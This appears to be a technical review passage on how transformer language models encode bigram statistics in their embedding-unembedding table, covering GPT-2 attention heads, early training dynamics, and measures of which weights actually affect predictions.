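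A model run on a single token should predict bigrams well if its training cut long texts into sequences at arbitrary points. Any token can then come first in a sequence, and the model must predict the next one from that token alone, for which the best prediction is P(b|a). But with sequences of 1,024 tokens, only one prediction in 1,024 is of this kind. And if every training sequence starts with a special marker or at the beginning of a document, the model is rarely trained to predict what follows an arbitrary token alone.

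The first position can also distort the result. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that the numbers in GPT-2's first position vector have exceptionally high variance. Adding this vector to the token's embedding raises σ, so the token makes up a smaller part of the normalised vector that the first layer reads. Placing a start marker before the token avoids that position, but the heads can then also attend to the marker, and the model predicts what follows the token at the start of a document.

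A single-token run shows what the model predicts but not which weights are responsible. If "York" comes first after "New", the direct path or any of the layers may have put it there. The run is still a useful check on M, because the layers override any pair that scores high in M but low in the run.

### Predecessors in GPT-2's first attention layer

Kamoda and colleagues used only the weights to study attention's role in detokenization, in which early layers combine the fragments of a split word into one representation. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", so a head that recombines the word has to attend from "iens" to "sap".

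A head decides where to attend by giving each earlier position a score and applying softmax to the scores. In the first layer, each input is a token embedding plus a position vector, divided by σ. Kamoda and colleagues fold the rest of the normalisation into the head's matrices and multiply out the score. It splits into six terms: one compares the two tokens, one compares their positions, two compare a token with a position, and two depend only on the earlier token or its position. If i is the current token and j the earlier one, the token-pair term is

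e_iᵀ W_QK e_j / (σ_i σ_j)

Here e_i and e_j are the two embeddings, and W_QK is the d by d matrix that the head uses to compare them. Without the division, this expression is an entry in the table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, which has one row and one column for each token, like M. W_QK lets the table be asymmetric even though GPT-2's embedding and unembedding matrices are tied.

Sorting the earlier tokens for a fixed current token gives a kind of predecessor list. For "iens", head 7 ranks "sap" first and "Al" second, which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", tokens near the top include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

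To test more than selected examples, Kamoda and colleagues compared each head's ranking of all 50,257 tokens with bigram counts from OpenWebText. They measured the match by AUROC, which is close to 1 when the tokens that often precede the current one rank highest, and 0.5 for a random order. Averaged over all current tokens, it was 0.88 for head 7 and 0.81 for head 11, but only 0.40 for head 1, which mostly favours copies of the current token. Frequency is a concern here too, because common tokens precede many others. A ranking by frequency alone would probably score well above 0.5, so its score would be a fairer baseline for the 0.88.

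These heads show that GPT-2's weights contain bigram relations outside M, but the heads use them to help the model interpret tokens it has already read, such as when they attend from "iens" back to "sap". To predict "iens" after "sap", GPT-2 has to give "iens" a high logit before it appears. Even a perfect list from head 7 therefore wouldn't show how strongly GPT-2 predicts the pair.

The table is also only one part of the head's calculation. The values of σ depend on both tokens and their positions, and the softmax depends on every other token the head can attend to. Kamoda and colleagues removed each term in turn and found that the term that compares positions, the term for the earlier token alone and the term for its position alone also had large effects on attention. In head 7, the term for the earlier token alone had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so it directs attention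 away from common tokens.

Tokens can be cleanly separated from positions in GPT-2 because it adds a learned position vector to each embedding. With rotary encoding, the distance between two tokens changes how their embeddings are compared, so each head has a separate table for every distance, and the table for a distance of one applies to adjacent tokens.

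## How bigram relations enter the weights during training

A model with no layers predicts best when its scores are the logs of the conditional probabilities, but training starts far from those scores. Under plain gradient descent, a pair's score first grows in proportion to how often the pair occurs in the text. A predecessor list made early in training can therefore rank tokens differently from one made at the end.

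### Token frequencies first, then bigrams

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, which came before their work on subnetworks, Chang and Bergen followed four models through training. Two were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time, and two were transformers built like GPT-2 and BERT. One model of each type predicted a token from the text before it, and the other used the text on both sides. The models had between 37 and 109 million parameters and trained for a million steps on books and Wikipedia articles.

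At each saved step, Chang and Bergen compared the models' predictions with overall token frequencies and with bigram probabilities. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ_b P(b) log₂ [P(b) / Q(b)]

where P is the counted distribution and Q is the model's. It is zero when the two agree.

All four models first approached the token frequencies, then moved away from them while still approaching the bigram probabilities, and finally moved away from the bigram probabilities too. The second phase is the evidence of bigram learning, since learning token frequencies alone could explain the initial approach to the bigram probabilities. For the models that read from left to right, the token frequencies were on average 3.86 bits from the bigram probabilities, so a model that had learned only the frequencies would already be that close.

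Models probably learn token frequencies before bigram relations because every position in the text provides evidence about token frequencies. If a model has an output bias, the gradient on the bias of token b is Q(b) − P(b), where Q(b) is the model's average probability for b. The gradient on M[b,a] has an extra factor of P(a) because only positions where a is the current token contribute to it.

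Chang and Bergen see no architectural reason for transformers to go through a bigram stage, because their transformers had to learn from scratch which positions are adjacent. This argument holds for BERT, which predicts a hidden token from its neighbours. But in GPT-2 the direct path carries the current token to the output in every context, without using position. These measurements describe the models' predictions and don't show which weights produced them.

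### The first steps of gradient descent

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived what the weights should contain early in training. Their transformer has attention layers but no MLP layers or normalisation. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, so the residual stream has V dimensions and the output matrix is V by V. Because there is no separate embedding matrix, the output matrix is itself the direct-path table M.

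Suppose all weights start at zero. Every logit is then zero, and the model gives every token a probability of 1/V. Putting Q(b|a) = 1/V into the gradient for a model with no layers shows that one step with learning rate η produces exactly

M[b,a] = η [P(a) P(b|a) − P(a)/V]

The product P(a)P(b|a) is the joint frequency, the share of all positions where a is followed by b. The second term centres the table, so that the scores in each column add up to zero. Call the table in square brackets B. As long as the predictions stay close to uniform, each further step adds nearly the same amount, so after s steps M is close to sηB. Im and colleagues prove that

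‖M − sηB‖ ≤ 3s²η²

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a model with L layers and sequences of T tokens, the proof requires sη to be at most 5/(8√T) and at most 1/(12L). It also requires T ≥ 60, V ≥ 500 and L ≤ √T/4. The weights can start at small random values instead of zero if η is at least 1/T and V at least T, in which case the bound holds with high probability.

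These conditions cover very little training. With three layers and 200 tokens per sequence, sη can be at most 0.028, which allows five steps at a learning rate of 0.005. After those five steps, a pair that makes up 1% of the text would have a score of about 0.00025, too small to affect the predictions noticeably. The theorem therefore describes a period well before the bigram stage that Chang and Bergen observed.

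The bound is also loose. If ten pairs each made up 1% of the text and all others were negligible, ‖B‖ would be about 0.03, and the bound would allow an error larger than sηB from the third step on. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the formula stays useful for longer than the bound guarantees.

The other weights start to change later. The gradient reaches the value matrices, which determine what an attention layer outputs, only through the output matrix. It reaches the matrices that determine where a layer attends only through both the value and output matrices. The table below gives the size of the factor multiplying each leading term, the main part of the weights in the theorem.

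| Weights | What the leading term combines | Factor after five steps at η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | Bigram frequencies | 0.025 |
| Value matrices | Bigrams and words from earlier in the context | 0.00025 |
| Attention matrices | Which earlier tokens help predict the next one | 0.00000002 |

The layers contribute almost nothing this early in training, so the direct path carries nearly all the bigram information and M is not yet a remainder.

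### How the two lists change

In a successor list, the current token is fixed, so P(a) multiplies every score equally. The tokens are in order of P(b|a) from the first step, as they are at the optimum, and only the gaps between their scores change. If one successor is ten times as likely as another, its score is about ten times as high at first and 2.3 points higher at the optimum.

The tokens in a predecessor list have different values of P(a), so their order can change during training. In the early list for "York", "of" ranks above "New" because it precedes "York" 600 times and "New" does so 500 times. At the optimum, "New" ranks above "of" because "York" follows "New" half the time but follows "of" only 3% of the time.

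The log-softmax does not correct the order of the scores early in training. While all scores are close to zero, log Z(a) is close to log V in every column, so subtracting it changes every score in the row by nearly the same amount. Dividing each column by P(a) would order the early scores by conditional probability, but at the end of training it would distort a list that was already correct.

The change also happens at different times for different tokens. The gradient includes the factor P(a), so a token that is a thousand times rarer than another needs about a thousand times as many steps to reach the same stage, at least in a model with no layers and a freely adjustable table. So one predecessor list can contain common tokens whose scores are close to log conditional probabilities and rare tokens whose scores still reflect joint frequency.

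All of this assumes plain gradient descent. Under sign descent, which Kunstner and Bach use as a proxy for Adam, the first step raises the score of every pair with P(b|a) above 1/V by the same amount and lowers the score of every pair below it, so "New" and "of" would be tied as predecessors of "York". An early checkpoint of a typical model may therefore show much less of the joint-frequency ordering than the theorem implies.

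### Tests on stories and on Pythia

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this type on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They measured the cosine between each weight matrix and its predicted leading term, treating each matrix as one long vector. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine for the output matrix never fell below 0.998 over 100 passes through the data. With a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces, it stayed above 0.997 for ten passes.

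The agreement lasted far longer than the theorem guarantees, since 100 passes are 3,200 steps. But learning was still slow at this rate. Even at the end, the formula gives a score of only 0.16 to a pair that makes up 1% of the text, so high agreement is not very surprising.

In a harder test, with a learning rate of 0.05, the cosines of all the matrices were at least 0.9 after 30 passes and still above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.35. A cosine of 0.7 means that the leading term accounts for about half of the matrix's squared length, so joint frequencies were still a large part of the table.

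Im and colleagues then removed the leading term from one matrix at a time in this trained model. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, slightly worse than uniform guessing. For the value matrices the loss rose to between 6.19 and 6.53, and for the attention matrices it hardly changed. This fits the order in which the theorem predicts the weights will grow. However, they report no control that removed an equally large part of the output matrix in another direction, so the rise to 8.29 might be partly due to how much they removed.

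A high cosine is also weak evidence that the scores for rare pairs are right. Suppose 100 pairs each make up 0.1% of a text and a million rarer pairs share the remaining 90% equally. A table with the correct frequencies for the 100 common pairs and zeros for all the others would still have a cosine of about 0.996 with the joint-frequency table. The list for an uncommon token could therefore be wrong even when the cosine is close to 1.

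The paper also prints plausible lists, such as "ball", "car", "truck" and "dress" for "red". These come from B, the counted table of joint frequencies, rather than from the trained weights, so they don't test whether the model learned those frequencies. Im and colleagues also selected the words from the 30 highest entries.

They also tested a practical model, Pythia-1.4B, which has MLP layers and a narrow residual stream. They ran it on each token alone and collected the vectors before and after every layer. From these they calculated how similar the model makes each pair of tokens, and compared this with the similarities that the leading terms predict from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText. Early in training, the layers' output vectors agreed strongly with the predictions for the value matrices at every layer. The attention weights agreed at every layer except the first. The agreement then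 declined gradually, starting in the earlier layers. Text from FineWeb, another web collection, gave very similar results.

These comparisons support the theory's account of the layers in a realistic model. But none of them involves Pythia's output matrix or the product W_U W_E, so they don't show whether Pythia's M ever resembled a table of joint frequencies.

### What a narrow model changes

The theorem's M has V² independent entries, whereas in an ordinary model M is the product of two thin matrices. Suppose W_U and W_E start with small random values, so that the predictions are close to uniform. To first order in η, one step of gradient descent on both matrices changes their product by

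ΔM = η (B W_Eᵀ W_E + W_U W_Uᵀ B)

If the embeddings had length 1 and were orthogonal, W_Eᵀ W_E would be the identity matrix, and the first term would be exactly B. The second term would also be exactly B if the unembeddings met the same conditions. But V vectors can be orthogonal only if the width is at least V. In a narrower model, the embeddings overlap, so each token's score for "York" also includes part of other tokens' scores.

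The effect is large for rare tokens. Two random vectors of length 1 in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.06, positive or negative. The 600 occurrences of "of" before "York" would therefore raise or lower another token's score by the equivalent of about 37 occurrences. This noise would hide a token that precedes "York" only once. Until training has arranged the embeddings so that these overlaps distort the scores less, a predecessor list from a narrow model should be reliable for the most common pairs at best.

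### Where fixed bigrams go when M cannot change

Training can also store bigrams outside M. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 256-character sequences generated from the bigram probabilities of a small Shakespeare text. In each sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters had a single successor, chosen anew for that sequence. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "s" in the next. A model can learn the ordinary bigrams, which stay the same across sequences, but has to find a trigger's successor earlier in the same sequence.

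For their main experiments, Bietti and colleagues used two attention layers followed by a single linear feedforward matrix, W_F, of size d by d. They froze the embedding and unembedding matrices at random values, so M remained a table of small random numbers throughout training. The feedforward matrix could still learn a second table, W_U W_F W_E. They expected it to store the fixed bigrams as

W_F = Σ_a Σ_b log P(b|a) u_b e_aᵀ

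where e_a is the embedding of a, and u_b is the unembedding of b, written as a column. With a width of 128 and only 65 characters, the random vectors were nearly orthogonal. Multiplying W_F by u_bᵀ on the left and e_a on the right therefore picks out approximately log P(b|a).

To check this during training, they applied softmax to each column of W_U W_F W_E and measured its KL divergence from the true bigram distribution. They averaged the results over all 65 characters, giving rare characters the same weight as common ones. This is a stricter test than the cosine between whole tables. It uses only W_F and the two frozen matrices, so the attention layers can't improve the result.

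The divergence fell quickly early in training, well before the model could reliably predict what followed the triggers. Bietti and colleagues explain that the current character's embedding is a strong signal from the start, whereas attention is at first spread over the whole sequence and contributes mostly noise. In a separate experiment without W_F, the attention weights learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned which character each attended character should predict. The second layer's attention was then easier to learn than the first's. Learning began at the output and moved back through the model, as in the theory of Im and colleagues.

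The speed difference depends partly on the data. Learning to predict the tokens that follow triggers took longer when there were fewer triggers, or when the triggers were rare or varied between sequences. The fixed bigrams were also learned faster because they applied to most positions in the text.

The two papers give different formulas for a bigram table because they describe different stages of learning. The gradient on W_F is a sum over pairs (a, b) of P(a) times the error in the model's probability for b after a. Starting from zero, W_F therefore first stores centred joint frequencies, as the output matrix does in the model of Im and colleagues. With further training on the current character alone, W_F would approach the log conditional probabilities.

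In the full model, the match between W_F and the bigrams became slightly worse again later in training. Bietti and colleagues suggest that W_F began using the attention layers' output, which helps select between a fixed bigram and one specific to the sequence. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks in Pythia 1B also matched the counts best partway through training. A checkpoint from the middle of training may therefore contain a cleaner bigram table than the finished model, though not necessarily in M.

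## Which large scores matter to the model's predictions

A large score in M can have almost no effect on what a trained model predicts. For example, "utions" has a large score after "IN" in the one-layer model with 4,096 tokens, but the pair never occurs in the training text, and the rest of the model lowers the logit of "utions" enough that the score hardly matters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson measured how much individual connections in this model change its predictions, and whether the changes make the predictions better or worse. Sorting by these measures gives a more sensible list for "IN" than sorting by score, but computing them requires running the model on a large amount of text.

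### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights

The model has 2.9 million parameters, with four attention heads, an MLP layer of 1,024 units, untied embeddings and no biases. Turner and colleagues trained it on 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of the model's odd scores.

They then rewrote the model as a set of virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. Every entry of M is a virtual weight from a current token to the logit of a next token. Some virtual weights are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions and exist because many relations must share 256 dimensions. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights.

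Tokens and logits are easy to interpret, but a single MLP unit often responds to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to produce the same output with only a few of its units active at a time. Many of its 4,096 units, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as Chinese text. The transcoder doesn't copy the MLP perfectly, so they add the difference back to the logits, which makes the rewritten model's predictions exactly the same as the original's.

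The virtual weights fall into six families, whose sizes follow from the model's dimensions:

| From | To | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Logit, directly | 21.0 |
| Token or position | Feature, directly | 21.0 |
| Feature | Logit | 16.8 |
| Token or position | Logit, through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Token or position | Feature, through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score | 104.9 |
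| All six families | | 331.4 |

M makes up 16.8 million of the 21.0 million weights in the top row, and the other 4.2 million connect the model's 1,024 positions to the logits. M is about 5% of the rewritten model.

In the rewritten model, one can set a single virtual weight to zero without changing the others, which is impossible by editing the original matrices.

### How much a weight changes the predictions

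Turner and colleagues define a weight's effectiveness as an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the weight and without it. To calculate it, they find the variance, under the model's output probabilities, of the amounts the weight adds to the logits, then average over the text and halve the result. The variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the predictions.

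For an entry of M the calculation is short. Whenever the current token is a, the entry adds M[b,a] to the logit of b and nothing to the others. If Q(b|x) is the model's full probability for b in context x, the variance is M[b,a]² Q(b|x) (1 − Q(b|x)), and so

effectiveness = ½ P(a) M[b,a]² × average of Q(b|x) (1 − Q(b|x)) over contexts ending in a

A large score therefore has little effect if the model as a whole gives b almost no probability after a.

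Suppose a model has three tokens that can follow "New", which makes up 10% of the text. The text never contains "New ham", but M gives "ham" the highest score of the three. The layers then lower the logit for "ham" so far that its final probability is always 0.001.

| Next token | Score in M | Model's probability | Share in the text | Effectiveness | Rise in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
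| ham | 4 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0008 | −0.0001 |
| York | 2 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.0480 | 0.0469 |
| Jersey | 1 | 0.399 | 0.4 | 0.0120 | 0.0109 |

For "York", the effectiveness is ½ × 0.1 × 2² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048. Sorting by effectiveness moves "ham" from first place to last. The results are in nats, the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms, so they can be compared directly with changes in the loss.

The estimate is least accurate for large scores on tokens that the model predicts with probability near 1. Suppose the score of "Obama" after "Barack" is 6 and the model's probability for it is 0.99. The formula gives 0.18 nats per occurrence of "Barack", but the true divergence is about 1.55. The factor Q(1 − Q) is small because Q is close to 1 with the weight in place, but removing the weight would lower the probability to about 0.2. For M, computing the divergence exactly from the same probabilities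 avoids this error.

### Whether the change is an improvement

Effectiveness has no sign, so it can't tell a good connection from a bad one. The last column of the table above gives what Turner and colleagues call helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. A weight is helpful if the loss rises without it and harmful if the loss falls. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to find out which effect is larger. The measurement is expensive for the three families that lead to features or attention scores, but for the three that lead to logits there is an exact formula that is cheap to compute. Applied to M, it is

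helpfulness = P(a) × average of log(1 − Q(b|x) (1 − e^(−M[b,a]))) + P(a) P(b|a) M[b,a]

again averaging over contexts ending in a. If the score is positive, removing it leaves more probability for all the other tokens, which is why the first term is negative. The second term is the cost of making b less likely in the places where it does come next.

If b never follows a, only the first term remains, so any positive score for the pair is harmful and any negative score is helpful. A count of zero therefore shows that the score of "utions" after "IN" is harmful, but not how harmful it is.

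Helpfulness is also related to the gradient on M. Rearranging the formula gives

helpfulness = KL divergence − M[b,a] × ∂L/∂M[b,a]

where the divergence is the exact one between the predictions with and without the weight. It is never negative, so a weight can be harmful only if its gradient isn't zero. If training could adjust every score in M separately, it would lower the score of "utions" after "IN" until the gradient nearly vanished. A large harmful score is therefore a sign that something prevented this correction, either the narrow matrices or a training run that ended too soon. The formula also helps explain why the two measures agree on well-learned pairs, since with a gradient near zero, helpfulness equals the divergence that effectiveness estimates.

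Both measures have a weakness: they depend on the arbitrary constant in each column of M. Removing a weight sets its score to zero, but zero has no special meaning in a column. In the example, subtracting 2 from every score after "New" leaves the predictions unchanged, but the score and effectiveness of "York" become zero, so it falls from first place to last. Subtracting the average row of W_U before applying either measure avoids this.

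### "IN" and "utions"

In the trained model, the score of "utions" after "IN" is the largest in its column, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the column's most effective scores. Because P(a) is the same for the whole column, the difference must come from the model's probabilities. Attention and the MLP leave "utions" with so little probability after "IN" that its large score barely changes the prediction.

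Sorting the column by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. "E" completes ACETYLCHOLINE, and "T" follows "IN" even more often. The other tokens near the top are also upper-case continuations, which makes sense because "IN" without a space in front mostly occurs inside words in capitals. Sorting by helpfulness gives mostly the same top tokens. Discarding scores below a threshold for either measure and sorting the rest by size also leaves upper-case continuations.

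The scores in the column roughly follow a normal distribution, and the median size is about a third of the largest. Effectiveness varies far more, spanning ten orders of magnitude, and its maximum is 10,000 times its median. Only a small fraction of the scores have much effect, and a score's size is a poor guide to which ones do.

Part of the improvement in the list comes from the model's predictions rather than from M. Suppose M gives one token a score of 0.5 and the layers raise its probability to 0.5, while another token has a score of 4 and a probability of 0.001. Their effectiveness per occurrence of the current token is 0.031 and 0.008, so the token with the much smaller score ranks higher. A list sorted by effectiveness can therefore resemble a list of the model's likeliest next tokens, whichever part of the model produces those predictions. Discarding the ineffective scores and then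 sorting the rest by size keeps more of the information in M.

### Toy models in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows what a language model's table would contain if the model had unlimited dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, avoided this problem by choosing the correct table themselves. They trained a small network to imitate a sparse 128 by 128 table while passing all 128 inputs through 16 dimensions. One of their definitions of interference is the difference between the actual and ideal weights. Another, which the later study of the language model uses, is based on the change in loss from removing a weight. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. When they trained two networks from different random starting points, the real weights tended to agree across the networks, but the interference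 weights did not. They ask readers to treat these early results with low confidence.

The comparison of two networks suggests a way to test M without text. Tables from two language models with the same tokenizer have the same rows and columns, so one can compare them entry by entry after centring the columns. A score that is high in both models is more likely to reflect the training text than one that is high in only one. The test requires a second trained model, and agreement wouldn't prove that either model uses the score. In the simplest toy network, which had to reproduce its input, the interference weights also became more structured with longer training, though they still differed between the two runs.

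Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, criticise the toy study for removing one weight at a time, which misses effects that appear only when several weights change together. They rebuilt the toy network with one change, freezing the matrix that compresses the inputs, because this reproduced the original behaviour most reliably. They then trained a ranking of the weights. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked weights, and adjusts the ranking to lower the loss. The ranking separated real from interference weights much better than weight size and the other simple measures in the toy study. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights also gave a lower loss than the complete network.

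That last result is good evidence that interference weights make the toy network somewhat less accurate, and that looking at joint effects can identify many of them. Deleting single entries frees the table from its limit of 16 dimensions, which makes the result less surprising. Arora and colleagues did not apply the method to a language model's token table.

### Size and helpfulness in the other families

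To see whether "IN" is typical, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, with extra weights from the extremes of effectiveness, and measured how helpful each was on a billion tokens. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. In the middle range, some weights were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Sorting by size instead produced such a gap in only some families.

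The family that includes M follows the same pattern, which is better evidence about M than a single column is. However, the sample averages fewer than 200 weights per family, and M's family also includes the position weights. The sample supports the general rule that M's most effective scores are helpful, but it doesn't show how often the top of an ordinary successor list is wrong.

Ranking weights by raw size works well in some cases. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights raise the logits of the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". These large weights help the model's predictions, and sorting by effectiveness instead hardly changes the list.

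Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights favour tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list. However, some of the feature's most harmful weights are effective enough to stay among the helpful ones, so a highly ranked weight isn't necessarily useful.

A third feature responds to line breaks, usually in blocks of code. A token's position has little net effect on this feature, even though the largest positive direct inputs come from positions. The positions also reach the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. The direct token weights that matter most include strong negative ones from other kinds of white space, which stop the feature from responding to those tokens unless attention provides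 much more input.

### How many weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues removed weights from the rewritten model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for training. The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly.

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
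| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

Removing 70% of the weights raised the perplexity from about 29.4 to 29.7, and removing 85% raised it to about 31.5. Removing the smallest weights first gave worse results at every stage. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, severely damaged the predictions.

These figures cover all six families together. M contains only 5% of the weights, so a loss of 0.01 nats after removing 70% of all weights doesn't show whether M lost most of its entries or hardly any. Weights that act directly on the logits are generally more effective than those that act inside the model, so M probably keeps a larger share of its entries than the average family. Turner and colleagues also removed weights from each family separately. Ranking weights by effectiveness worked better than ranking them by size in every family, including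 the one that contains M, except among the negative weights from features to logits.

Even so, tens of millions of helpful weights remain in a model that started with 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. The share was still tens of percent when Turner and colleagues counted only the weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

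This count overstates how much there is to understand, because most of the helpful weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% provide 99%. The count also includes negative scores for pairs that never occur, which are helpful by definition even if removing them would barely change the model's predictions.

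Harmful weights were common in the sample but weak. Their combined harm was about a thirteenth of the combined help from the helpful weights. Scaling the sample up to the whole model, and assuming the effects add up, suggests that the harmful weights together raise the loss by about 0.5 nats. This estimate is rough because a few large weights dominate such a sum, and removing many weights at once can have a different effect than removing them one at a time.

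### The objection that the measures need text

An advantage of reading M is that it requires only the two matrices, whereas both measures also require text. Turner and colleagues ran the model on about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness, more than five times as many as they used to train it. Outside researchers often have a model's weights but not its training text, and a different text would give different values for P(a), P(b|a) and Q.

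Effectiveness and helpfulness show whether the model depends on a particular score in M, which bigram counts from the training text can't show. Counting would show that "utions" never follows "IN". But if "E" often follows "IN" and the layers already predict it, M's contribution may be unnecessary, and the counts wouldn't reveal that.

Estimating Q from M alone would require no text, but it would not show which large scores matter to the model's predictions. In the softmax of the column for "IN", "utions" has the highest probability, so it would most likely still rank first. We can tell that its score has little effect only by using the rest of the model.

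A compromise is to run the whole model once on "IN", preceded by the marker that begins each of its training sequences, and take Q from that run. P(a) is constant within a successor list, so ranking the list doesn't require token frequencies. However, this run covers only one context, whereas the full measure averages over all the contexts in which "IN" occurs. The difference could be large for "IN", because it mostly appears in the middle of capitalised words.

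When text is available, measuring the helpfulness of M's entries takes little computation. Both formulas need only the model's output probabilities, which an ordinary run produces, so one pass through the text can score all 16.8 million entries. The weights inside the model take much more computation, because measuring their helpfulness means removing them one at a time.

### A better measure or a better basis

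Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking weights would make the model much easier to read. They argue that tens of percent of the virtual weights are helpful, and that removing the least effective weights first already cuts the model to a similar share before the loss rises. Even a perfect ranking would leave tens of millions of weights. They propose looking for a different basis, or set of units to connect, in which the same model needs far fewer connections.

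In M, for example, tokens that end a word tend to lead to tokens that begin a new one. With 2,000 tokens of each kind, this regularity takes up 4 million entries in the table, all of which may be helpful. A description that groups tokens could express most of it with a single number. A method that only deletes entries can't find that description, because the entries aren't noise.

The argument is strongest for someone who wants to understand the whole model without losing any accuracy. If 90% of the helpfulness is enough, the estimate of 2.43% suggests that a better ranking could still achieve a lot, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The argument matters less for a single successor list, where the reader wants the ten or twenty tokens that M promotes most and the existing measures already removed "utions". A new basis would also have a disadvantage for M in particular, because tokens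 need no interpretation, whereas someone would have to work out what each group of tokens means and check that the model treats its members alike.

Some researchers are looking for new units in the parameters themselves. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a method called VPD split about 28 million parameters of a four-layer language model into 38,912 components, each a rank-one matrix. According to the survey, no one has tested whether such components separate real connections from interference in a case where the interference is known. VPD also left out the embedding parameters, so it doesn't yet offer a new way to read M.
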